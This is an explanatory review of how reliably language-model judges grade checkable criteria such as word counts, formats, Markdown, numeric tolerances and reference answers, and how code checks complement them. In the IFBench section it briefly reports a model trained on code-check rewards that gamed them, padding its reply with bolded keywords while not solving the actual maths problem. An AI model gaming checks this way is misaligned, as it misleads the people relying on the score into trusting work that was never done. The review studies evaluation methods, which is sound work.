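How items are split into tokens seems to matter even less when a model counts whole items. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on counting the items in lists of 3 to 15. On lists of common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%. All seven models did better on random strings, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each string takes about four times as many tokens as a word. If splitting items into fragments were the main obstacle, the models should have done worse. However, random strings are also more distinctive than common words, which may make them easier to tell apart.

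The wrong answers look more like estimates than slips in counting. Several models tended to answer with a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. In one comparison, Qwen 2.5-32B correctly counted every list of 10 items but only 5% of lists of 11. When Llama 3.1-70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low. A judge that counts 11 items as 12 would wrongly pass the list under "exactly 12 examples" and wrongly fail it under "exactly 11 examples".

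Ait Hou and colleagues then used a linear probe to look for the correct count inside the models. The probe is a simple formula fitted to predict the count from a model's internal activity just before it answers. When a model answered wrongly, the probe recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) similarly describes miscounting as a routing failure, in which the count exists inside the model but does not reach the output.

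A successful probe does not prove that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) could read the count from part of the models' internal state at the end of the prompt, but changing that part did not change the models' answers. In three of six models, shifting the count at every item in the sequence did change the answer. These models seem to use count information spread across the items, so the readable total at the end may be a by-product.

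The count is less clear when the items are scattered through a long text. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 short records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many there were. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. In Qwen3-8B, attention spread over all the records at once, and the internal states for successive records overlapped. A classifier that used these states to predict how many records had appeared so far was right only 46% of the time.

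### What reasoning changes

With reasoning on, the same model listed the records one by one. Before each new entry, some of its attention heads (components that look up earlier text) focused on the next record in the passage. The classifier's accuracy rose to 98%, so the model's internal count had become much clearer. Across 12 groups of models, reasoning raised average counting accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

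Listing items one by one can still go wrong at any step. If a model has a chance γ of mishandling each item, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of counting N items correctly is

(1 − γ)^N

A model that makes errors on 1% of items counts three items correctly 97% of the time and twenty items 82% of the time. At a 5% error rate, those figures fall to 86% and 36%. Shan and colleagues found that Ministral 3-8B with reasoning counted five records correctly in 96.7% of 1,000-token passages but only 70% of 20,000-token ones. By the same calculation, its error rate per record rose from under 1% to about 7%.

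Reasoning helps less when the items are identical. Dai and Fan gave 205 models rows of repeated symbols and measured up to what length each model usually gave the exact count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Beyond its limit, a model often gave a round number or missed the true count by exactly 100. In 77 models whose reasoning could be switched on and off, switching it on changed the limit by a median of zero, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

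Dai and Fan argue that written notes help only if the model can connect each note to a place in the text. If a model writes "25 so far" partway through a row of identical symbols, it has no way to find the 25th symbol again. Bullet points usually differ in wording, so a judge can list them and look each one up. Most counts in rubrics involve distinguishable items like these, so the test with scattered records is the better guide to them.

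These results suggest that current reasoning models can reliably count a few distinct bullets, steps or headings. Even on the harder task of counting identical symbols, Claude Fable 5, for example, was right up to 317 symbols, apart from a few isolated errors. Checking an exact limit of 300 words is riskier, because the judge has to count hundreds of items without an error.

Whether a counting error changes the verdict also depends on the criterion. If a reply has 300 words, a judge that estimates 280 will still grade "between 200 and 400 words" correctly, but it will wrongly fail the reply on "exactly 300 words". Rough estimates are most likely to cause wrong verdicts when the true count is close to the limit. In the counting studies, models had to give a number, whereas a judge only has to decide whether the count meets the criterion, so the studies' error rates do not apply directly to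 verdicts.

### What to count

Suppose a criterion allows at most 12 words, and the shop replies, "Use a drop-off point, e.g. a post office or a corner shop." The reply passes if the text is split at spaces, which gives 12 words, but fails if "drop" and "off" are counted separately, which gives 13. Both ways of counting are defensible.

Defining "word" can settle the count. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tells models in several length instructions that a word is anything between spaces, and her grading program counts the same way. By that rule the reply has 12 words. The rule oddly counts a dash with a space on each side as a word too, but the writer and the grader will agree on the count.

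It can also be unclear what counts as one sentence or paragraph. A program that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a space would count two sentences in the shop's reply, because of "e.g.". A bulleted list could be one paragraph, several, or none. Examples are even harder to count, because the unit depends on meaning and can't be identified by a rule about spaces or punctuation. "You can return most appliances, such as kettles, toasters and irons, whether steam or dry" gives three examples if irons are one kind of appliance and four if steam irons and dry irons are separate.

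The criterion also has to state which part of the text to count. A reply with 290 words of body text and 15 words of headings breaks a 300-word limit only if headings count, so two judges without a rule on headings could both count correctly and return opposite verdicts. A prompt in *VerIF* (2025) that turns instructions into separate criteria uses a 300-word limit as an example and requires the criterion to state whether it covers the entire text or one section. A judge prompt in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) states that limits on total words and on words per sentence exclude titles and subsection titles.

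Sometimes the text to be counted is missing. In another example from Lee and colleagues, the instruction is to give a game's age rating, followed by an unemotional explanation of at most 50 characters. The response contains only the rating. A missing explanation has zero characters, so on a literal reading it could meet the criterion that the explanation stay within 50 characters. The annotators marked that criterion as unmet, following their rule that "no" covers anything violated or missing. They also marked the criteria requiring an explanation and an unemotional tone as unmet, so the response failed three criteria for one omission.

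A researcher can ask the judge to number the items it counted, to see whether it miscounted or used a different unit. If the judge lists 11 examples and reports 12, it has miscounted. If it correctly reports four items because it lists steam irons and dry irons separately, while someone else groups them and counts three, the two are using different units. Without the list, a benchmark records both cases simply as wrong verdicts.

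### Syntax, layout and order

Format criteria cover at least three kinds of requirement, and judges can fail at each for different reasons.

Syntax concerns whether a text obeys the rules of a formal notation such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data. A single missing bracket makes JSON invalid, and a program that needs the data will reject it. A language model may overlook the error because it can still easily interpret the data.

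The surrounding text can also break a syntax requirement. In an example from *Verifiable Format Control for Large Language Model Generations* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the entire output must be in JSON, but a model wrote a sentence introducing the JSON and another describing it afterwards. The response counted as incorrect, although it would have met the weaker criterion "contains JSON". A judge that looks for JSON and finds it could easily pass this response.

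Layout is how the parts of a text are arranged, for example in a table or under two headings. Judges read text as a sequence, which makes some layouts hard to check. Lee and colleagues include a floor plan drawn with underscores and vertical bars. The annotators agreed that the response used the required symbols and labelled the rooms, but not that the outer walls enclosed everything. A judge only has to find the symbols to check them, but checking the walls requires working out which characters stand above and below one another, which means tracking positions along every line.

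Order criteria require a particular sequence, such as a list that runs from oldest to newest. To confirm the order of n items, the judge needs n − 1 comparisons, because the list is in order if no item is older than the one before it. One pair in the wrong order is enough to fail the criterion. The judge must also know the dates, so grading a list of inventions without years requires factual knowledge. In the benchmark by Pan and colleagues, results on ordering ranged from 61% for GPT-4o to 95% for gpt-oss-120b. Differences in how well the judges compare items or know the dates could explain this wide spread.

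These requirements can conflict with counts. A response that is a single JSON object has no ordinary sentences for a program to count, so Vasileva never combined the JSON requirement with a sentence count or with 11 other requirements, most of which concern sentences or paragraphs.

### Raw markup and the rendered page

Many models format their responses in Markdown, which uses symbols to mark headings, bold type and tables. An app usually converts the symbols into a formatted page before the user sees them, but a judge normally receives the raw text. The raw text and the formatted page can support different verdicts, as these examples from common versions of Markdown show.

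| Raw text | Rendered page | Criterion in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A short line in bold, without a heading symbol | A line that looks like a heading | Has two headings |
| "#Refund", with no space after the symbol | The literal text "#Refund" | Has two headings |
| Rows divided by vertical bars, with no line of dashes under the first row | Ordinary text with bars in it | Is laid out as a table |
| List items numbered 1, 1 and 1 | List items numbered 1, 2 and 3 | Numbers the steps in order |
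| A word in italics, marked with the HTML tag "em" | The word in italics, without the tag | Does not contain the letter "e" |

Whether to grade the raw or the rendered version depends on how the customer sees the reply. If the shop sends its replies by text message, the customer will see the raw symbols, and a table made of vertical bars will be hard to read. If the shop displays replies on a web page, the rendered version matters. A rubric writer can prevent confusion by naming the version, as in "has two Markdown headings" or "appears to the customer under two headings".

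Anyone who writes a grading program has to make the same choice. Vasileva's program removes the symbols for bold, italics and headings before it checks a response, but keeps bullets, code blocks and tables. One of her criteria requires an exact number of list items that begin with a hyphen. A response that uses asterisks would look the same on a rendered page, but the program would find no valid items. That verdict is correct because the instruction specifies the hyphen, but it would be wrong if the criterion required only a bulleted list.

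### Tests of judges

A model that fails to write to a given length or format may still grade it correctly. Vasileva tested 15 models as writers, using a program to grade every requirement. GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of the individual requirements and Kimi K2.6 met 15.5%. But a writer aiming for exactly 50 words has to control the length while choosing the words, whereas a judge can number the words in a finished text.

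Wang and colleagues tested judges on 200 samples with format requirements. Compared with human judgment, GPT-4o's verdicts were 70% accurate and GPT-4o mini's were 59% accurate. Python programs written for the requirements were right every time. When the researchers repeated the same question 50 times with little randomness in the output, the average inconsistency rate was 25% for GPT-4o and 33% for GPT-4o mini.

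These figures are a poor guide to current judges. GPT-4o dates from 2024. Its 70% is close to the 67% it scored on format structure in Pan and colleagues' benchmark, where newer judges did much better. The comparison also favours programs, because Wang and colleagues kept only requirements a program could check. Their "format" requirements include word limits, grammar, language and topic, so the overall accuracy does not show whether the judges had trouble with counting, syntax or something else.

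*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) compares more recent judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with programs that check stated constraints, including limits on number and scope. The judges and the programs agreed on 96.3% of 2,981 checks, but Cohen's kappa was 0.16, barely above chance. Agreement could be high while kappa was low because violations were rare. The programs flagged 0.5% of the checks and the judges flagged 3.9%.

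These percentages imply that the judges flagged about 116 checks, including roughly 10 of the 15 or so that the programs flagged. Some of the other 100 or so may be real violations, because some programs test only one clause of a constraint, while a judge can assess the whole constraint. The judges could also mark a constraint as "stretched", which this comparison counted as not satisfied. Someone would have to read the disputed cases to establish how many are miscounts.

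## Stated numbers and factual claims

A judge can count bullet points from the reply alone, but it usually needs the expected value, a source or its own knowledge to tell whether a figure is right.

Suppose the kettle shop asks a model for a sales report and supplies a table that lists 1,000 kettles sold and 124 returned. Three criteria about the return rate look much alike:

| Criterion | What the judge has to do | How it can fail |
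|---|---|---|
| Reports a return rate of 12.4% | Find the rate and compare it with 12.4% | Accepts a figure that is too far off, or rejects an equivalent one |
| Gives a return rate that follows from the sales table | Find the right entries and divide 124 by 1,000 | Uses the wrong entries, or miscalculates |
| Gives the true return rate | Know or find out how many kettles customers returned | Accepts a plausible figure, or rejects a surprising one |

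The three verdicts can differ. If the warehouse forgot to log 20 returns, the true rate is 14.4%. A report that gives 12.4% then meets the first two criteria and fails the third, while a report that gives 14.4% fails the first two and meets the third. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, similarly separates support from truth. It sorts claims into grounded, verified but ungrounded, unverified and hallucinated, and deducts points only for claims that a checker has refuted, so an unverified claim loses no points.

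### How close a figure has to be

Suppose the report says that customers returned "about 12%" of kettles. Whether this meets the criterion "reports a return rate of 12.4%" depends on the tolerance, which the criterion doesn't state.

| Tolerance | Accepted values | Verdict on "about 12%" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 12.4% | Unmet |
| Same value when rounded to a whole percent | 11.5% to just under 12.5% | Met |
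| Within 1% of the value | 12.28% to 12.52% | Unmet |
| Within 1 percentage point | 11.4% to 13.4% | Met |

Each of these rules is reasonable for some purpose. Adding "within 1%" is still ambiguous, because a judge could apply either of the last two. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, uses a strict rule unless the answer key states a tolerance. Its grading prompt counts 0.12 as wrong when the answer is 0.125.

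General rules about precision can also be ambiguous. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised a benchmark of short factual questions whose judge prompt required answers to be correct to the last significant figure. When they graded the same responses ten times, the verdicts disagreed on answers such as 180 stars per hour where the gold answer was 200. If 200 has one significant figure, 180 rounds to it and passes, but if it has three, 180 fails. They replaced the rule with an accepted range for each numeric question, such as 33.7586 to 33.8022 for a longitude of 33.7738. This change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5% to 58.4%.

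Dates raise the same problem. Under the guidelines for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), "December" is wrong if the expected answer is "December 20", but "December 20, in Paris" is right as long as the extra detail is correct. The answer key can also be too precise. Haas and colleagues found questions that asked only for a month and year but had a full date as the gold answer. A judge that required the full date would mark a complete answer wrong.

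Graders also need a rule for units. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a grading program that converts units, including Celsius and Kelvin, before it applies a 5% tolerance. This keeps the program from failing correct answers given in a different unit, but for temperatures the verdict depends on which scale the program converts to. If the correct answer is 20°C, an answer of 30°C is 50% too high in Celsius but only 3.4% too high in kelvins.

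Sometimes the criterion must also name the method of calculation. If customers returned 10 of 100 kettles in May and 90 of 500 in June, the average of the monthly rates is 14%, but the rate for both months together is 16.7%. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) shows how to settle such details in advance. For a question about a restaurant chain's spending, the rubric accepts only 11.8%, after rounding to one decimal place. Its supporting record specifies the date of the question and the use of the mean of the individual ratios rather than the ratio of the totals.

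A good tolerance reflects how much correct answers can vary. *SpatialBench* (2025), a biology benchmark, accepts a cell count within 50 of 1,374,915 because reasonable choices in filtering the data can change the count slightly. But any tolerance also hides errors smaller than itself. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested this by simulating 97 kinds of mistake in medical physics calculations. In one type of radiation calibration, checking the final answer never caught the omission of either of two required correction factors, because the effect on the result was too small. A rubric therefore needs a separate criterion for the method when the method matters.

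The tolerance can also change how models rank. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), the same small judge graded twelve models on Indian financial regulation. One model ranked second when figures had to match exactly, fourth with a tolerance of 0.1% and seventh with 1%.

When the correct answer is a whole number, tolerance hardly matters and judges do very well. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 compared final answers to maths problems with the correct integers and agreed with a rule-based program on 99.31% of 70,431 runs. Written answers leave more room for disagreement. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares human raters with a judge that has the official answers to legal questions. The judge passed only about 3% of the answers that humans considered wrong, but failed 15% of those they considered correct. Some of the answers it wrongly failed were accurate but less specific than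 the official ones.

### Figures derived from supplied material

A judge has to see the source to decide whether a claim follows from it. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the cost. A judge that saw only this careful answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

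Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. Every judge was more accurate with the source than any judge was without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

Giving judges material helps much less if it doesn't contain enough to settle the question. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested judges on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Qwen3-14B, an open model, answered each question in six set-ups, and three judges graded the 4,530 answers under three conditions. The judges saw the correct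 answer with its tolerance, the material the answering model had retrieved, or only the question and the response.

| Judge | What it saw | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Neither | 11.1% | 30.7% | 79.1% |
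| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Neither | 45.7% | 41.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Correct answer | 17.0% | 7.3% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neither | 58.0% | 22.4% | 59.8% |

The retrieved material improved the two smaller judges but made almost no difference to Claude's balanced accuracy. In most set-ups it consisted of at most eight passages, too few to establish a median over hundreds of papers. The result therefore doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' result, because their sources were the documents the claims were supposed to follow from.

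Even so, Claude passed 30.0% of wrong answers to questions about a single paper when it had the retrieved passages. Han and colleagues point out that such papers report figures for several devices. An efficiency of 16.5% may appear in the paper but belong to a control cell instead of the best one. The judge therefore has to check what a number describes as well as whether it appears in the source. The judge also had only the passages that the answering model retrieved, so it lacked any relevant passage that model missed.

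In one set-up, which came closer to testing calculation, the answering model wrote database queries, and the judge could inspect the queries and up to 50 rows of results. This reduced the share of wrong answers that Claude passed from 46.6% to 26.0%. Claude caught some subtle mistakes, such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median, but it also failed 24.2% of the correct answers. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so Claude's grades gave an accuracy of 52.2%, close to the true 52.6%.

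A judge can also find a mistake in a calculation and still give too much credit. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares judges with experts who marked students' maths solutions. In two of the cases it describes, the judge named the student's main error but still gave too high a score.

### Judging truth without the answer

If the judge has neither the value nor a source, it has to rely on what it learned in training. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages and found that judges without a reference answer tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of their verdicts in some settings, and a comparison with human labels on a subset showed that the changes were generally improvements.

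Other studies found smaller gains. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which the best judge's agreement with humans (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 to 0.75 with reference answers and 0.63 to 0.68 without them.

How much a reference answer helps should depend on whether the judge can answer the question correctly without it. *No Free Labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which financial professionals graded 1,200 responses. Without a reference, language-model judges agreed closely with these experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Expert-written references largely fixed the problem.

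A simple model shows why. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions and grades those perfectly. On the rest, it passes a share g of responses whether they are right or wrong. Its accuracy on the rest is g for correct responses and 1 − g for wrong ones, which averages one half. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

How readily a judge guesses "met" doesn't affect its balanced accuracy, so telling it to be stricter only trades false passes for false fails. In the solar-cell study, Claude's balanced accuracy without help matched that of a judge that knows 58% of the answers and guesses the rest. For Qwen3-14B, the figure was 13%. These percentages don't measure knowledge, since a judge may reject an impossible efficiency without knowing the right one.

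Putting the value in the criterion removes the need for k, because the judge only has to match the figure. Style can also influence the verdict less. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a decision model called Kev-4B chose between a right and a wrong answer, and its accuracy was 26.0 points lower when the wrong answer was more elaborate. The gap disappeared when the model graded against a reference.

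Without a reference, some judges err towards strictness and others towards leniency. In the solar-cell study, Claude failed 30.7% of correct answers and passed 11.1% of wrong ones. The two Qwen judges were more lenient, especially with answers that Qwen3-14B had written without looking anything up. Only 4.2% of those answers were correct, but both judges ranked this set-up first, with Qwen3-14B passing 67.9% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B passing 91.3%. This may be partly because the judges came from the same family as the answering model, as a judge with similar training may accept the same false figures that the model produces.

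### When the expected value is wrong or out of date

Matching a reply against an expected value is only as reliable as that value. Suppose the shop raises its return fee from $5 to $6, but nobody updates the criterion "states that the fee is $5". A judge following it will fail a reply with the new fee and pass one with the old fee. The second error is especially likely if the model being graded learned the old fee from the same outdated page as the rubric writer.

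Some judges override the criterion instead. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with false ones and told judges to grade against them. Half of the responses matched the reference, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it marked responses that matched the reference as wrong. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

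The random replacements were often absurd, such as naming someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. With plausible false answers, GPT-4o's drop on the science questions shrank from 48.7 to 22.0 points. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the drops but didn't remove them. Asking GPT-4o to reason first helped when the replacements were plausible but increased the drop on the science questions when they were random. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the tests, which suggests that newer judges have largely overcome what Lee, Hwang and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of judges.

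In physics marking, the danger was instead that models deferred to false solutions. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models with the official solution, a false solution or none. Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers, and false ones made the marks less accurate. This fits the other study if judges override a reference mainly when they are confident that it is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found that judges followed false references more readily on fast-changing facts, about which they probably have weaker beliefs. Rubrics are also most likely to be out of date on these facts, where judges are least likely to reject an outdated value.

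Faulty answer keys are not rare. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions because the question was ambiguous or sources conflicted. This share is probably higher than in an ordinary benchmark, because they had deliberately kept questions where leading models' answers were marked wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is faulty.

A correct reference can also mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. When Kumar and colleagues placed a correct reference summary beside a news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. Unlike a return rate, which has one right value, a summary can be accurate without resembling the reference.

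### Judges that can look things up

Retrieval can help when the reference answers are incomplete or outdated. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, built a grader called FactForm that first compares a response with the reference answers. If they don't settle whether the response is correct, FactForm uses a short note based on Wikipedia passages. The search uses only the question, so a wrong response can't bias it towards evidence that seems to support that response. If the note doesn't address the point either, the judge may use its own knowledge.

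Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with a judge that saw only the references. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a perfect grader gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, the two made these average errors:

| Grader | Average score lost by correct answers | Average score given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm was much less likely to reject correct answers missing from the references, but it gave more credit to wrong answers. Its average error over the two columns was still lower (0.077 versus 0.112). The improvement may not come from retrieval alone, because FactForm also makes the judge fill in a fixed form that a program converts into a score.

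In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an "agentic" judge (one that works in several steps) disagreed with the majority of human raters on 3.8% of criteria, with 2.4% false passes and 1.4% false fails. These rates combine all kinds of criteria, so they don't show how well the judge checks facts.

Search can also improve the criteria before grading starts. Haas and colleagues used models with web search to find sources that conflicted with the gold answers, and then corrected or removed the faulty questions. For facts that rarely change, this requires fewer searches than having the judge search for every response, and the judge grades every response against the same standard. For a fee or price that changes often, the criterion also needs a date, or the judge needs access to the current value.

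## Checking criteria with code

Judges make mistakes on some criteria that a few lines of code can decide without error. A program that searches for the letter "e" checks every letter, however long the reply is, and a program that compares two figures gives the same result each time. But if a program's rule differs from what the criterion means, the program misgrades every reply for which the two give different results.

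### What a program can decide exactly

A code check is exact if the rubric writer has defined every term in the criterion and the criterion depends only on the characters of the reply or on other data the program has. In the two sentences about the pond and the fox, a program finds an "e" in "near" and returns "unmet". Criteria that count Markdown bullets, limit the number of space-separated words, or require valid JSON can also meet both conditions.

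Code is especially useful for checking prohibitions and upper limits, because confirming that a response complies requires searching all of it, which takes a program very little compute. Code can check for banned characters and words, but not for banned topics. A simple program also can't determine whether "You should have your money within the week" promises a refund by 14 March, because that depends on what the sentence means and on the date of the reply.

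### IFEval and its two scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that checks responses with programs instead of judges. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more instructions drawn from 25 types. These include required keywords, forbidden words or commas, set numbers of words or bullet points, and formats such as JSON. None of the types tests whether a claim is true or whether the response leaves anything out.

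Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a program can fully verify very few instructions. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts "I do like the cake" in bold, the Markdown asterisks come between "P.S." and that sentence. A search for the exact phrase then wrongly fails an email that most people would accept.

To reduce such errors, IFEval also reports a loose score. A program removes the symbols for bold and italics, deletes the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), and deletes the last line (often "Hope it helps."). It tries every combination of these three changes, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the response, including the original. The loose verdict is "met" if any version passes.

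The loose score can therefore never be lower than the strict one. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of instructions by the strict score and 85.4% by the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a weaker model, followed 55.8% and 59.1%.

The loose score also adds false passes. If a reply has 310 words and its first line has 15, deleting that line brings the reply under a 300-word limit. If a reply breaks a ban on the name Brightway only in its first line, deleting that line removes the evidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

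The programs and prompts also had errors. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) describes an IFEval prompt that required the "#" character at least four times, although the function that counted characters accepted only the letters a to z. Another prompt asked for a sentence to be repeated word for word, including its commas, and also for a response without commas.

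### IFBench and the limits of checkable instructions

By 2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 instruction types, and they built IFBench with 58 new ones. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. Both benchmarks test how well models follow instructions when writing, so the scores don't measure how well they grade.

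Pyatkin and colleagues collected ideas for instructions from users and wrote others themselves, then kept those that a Python function could easily check. They acknowledge that this makes some instructions seem contrived, and that many constraints in real requests have no easily verifiable answer. One IFBench instruction requires every Nth word to be in French.

Some of the new types are also hard for a program to check exactly. One requires a minimum number of different people's names. A program can recognise names only from a list or with a statistical tool, and either could mistake "Will" in "Will the refund arrive?" for a person's name, so this check is less exact than counting commas.

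Passing every check does not make a response useful. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models with code checks as the reward. In one of their examples, the prompt contained a maths problem about the price of potted flowers and required certain keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The response repeated the keywords in bold over and over and did not solve the problem. A rubric for this prompt needs at least one criterion that only a judge can grade.

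### Dividing criteria between programs and judges

Three systems combine the two methods in different ways. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024) introduced ComplexBench in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*. It has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions about the responses. If a rule can settle a question, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response, and a program that people wrote for that question grades the extract. A judge answers the other questions.

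The extraction step is necessary because a limit often covers only part of a response. Suppose a user asks for an introduction to the Mona Lisa followed by a summary of at most 100 words. The extraction step has to separate the summary from the introduction before the program can count the summary's words.

Wen and colleagues compared their method with human answers on responses to 200 instructions, using a GPT-4 model from 2023 as the judge.

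| Questions | Judge with programs | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable by a rule (17%) | 95.4% | 82.0% |
| Open-ended (83%) | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| All | 87.8% | 85.6% |

The programs removed about three quarters of the disagreements on rule-based questions. The overall gain was only 2.3 percentage points because these questions are a small share of the total. Perfect programs would have added only about 3 points. A newer judge would probably make fewer mistakes, leaving less for the programs to correct.

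*VerIF* checks criteria on length, format and keywords with programs written by a language model, and all others with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B. It first tested this division on pairs of responses, where the task was to choose the one that followed the instruction better.

| Method | Pairs that differ on length, format or keywords | Pairs that differ on style or content | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
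| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the lower figures probably mean that a tie counted as a wrong choice. The programs did far better than the judge on the criteria meant for them, but they still failed to pick the right response in about 39% of those pairs. The developers checked by hand the programs written for their training data and found "nearly no errors", but they don't give an error rate. The pair test suggests that such programs can be much less reliable on other instructions.

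They then trained a model with different rewards and tested it on three benchmarks of instruction following.

| Reward during training | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs for length, format and keywords, judge for the rest | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| Judge for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| Judge for the rest, with length, format and keywords ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
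| Programs only, with the rest ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because both rewards cover every criterion. Using programs for the checkable criteria added 2 to 2.8 points. On IFEval, part of this gain may come from training on checks that resemble the benchmark's own. On CFBench, which covers a wider range of instructions, ignoring the checkable criteria gave the highest score, though by only one point.

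*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses code more cautiously. A language model writes a program for a criterion only if it is certain that the program can test the criterion exactly, and the prompt tells the model to decline in about 95% of cases. When there is a program, the judge still gives the response 25 scores from 0 to 100, and the system averages their mean with the program's result, which is either 0 or 100.

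Averaging the program's score with the judge's limits the damage from a bad program. One request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and the response was a jumble of Spanish, English and Chinese. The program passed it as Spanish, but the judge gave it 0, so the average on that criterion would be 50. But averaging also weakens a good program. If the program correctly gives 0 to a reply that exceeds a word limit and the judge gives it 90, the average is 45.

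The ablation, which removes one part of the system at a time, gives mixed results. The table shows how often the trained models satisfied every constraint in an instruction from FollowBench, another instruction-following benchmark.

| Training | Format | Style | Situation | Content | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and judge | 64.0% | 90.7% | 80.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| Judge only | 68.7% | 91.3% | 80.0% | 55.2% | 73.8% |
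| Programs only | 62.7% | 90.7% | 81.8% | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| No checklist training | 60.0% | 87.3% | 78.1% | 60.0% | 71.4% |

The combination had the highest average score. The programs were meant to check syntax and format, but the model trained without them scored 4.7 points higher on format. The whole advantage of adding programs came from content, which they were not meant to test. When the starting model had no previous instruction training, leaving out the programs raised the average from 51.7% to 55.3%.

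These training results are weak evidence about grading accuracy, because many other things affect what a model learns from a reward. ComplexBench provides better evidence because it compares individual verdicts with human ones. Its results support using code for criteria that a rule can settle, at least when people write the rules.

### How a working program gives a wrong verdict

A program can run without errors and still misgrade a criterion. The simplest check for "does not mention a competitor" searches the reply for names on a list. It passes a reply that mentions "the big electrical shop across the road", because that isn't a name on the list. It also passes a reply that names a competitor that opened last month, unless someone has updated the list.

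The same search can fail harmless replies. If a competitor is called Volt, a search that ignores capitalization will find the name in "a 230-volt kettle". If the shop cares only about its own statements, the search will also wrongly fail a reply that quotes the customer's question about Brightway. A longer list of names catches more violations but also creates more accidental matches.

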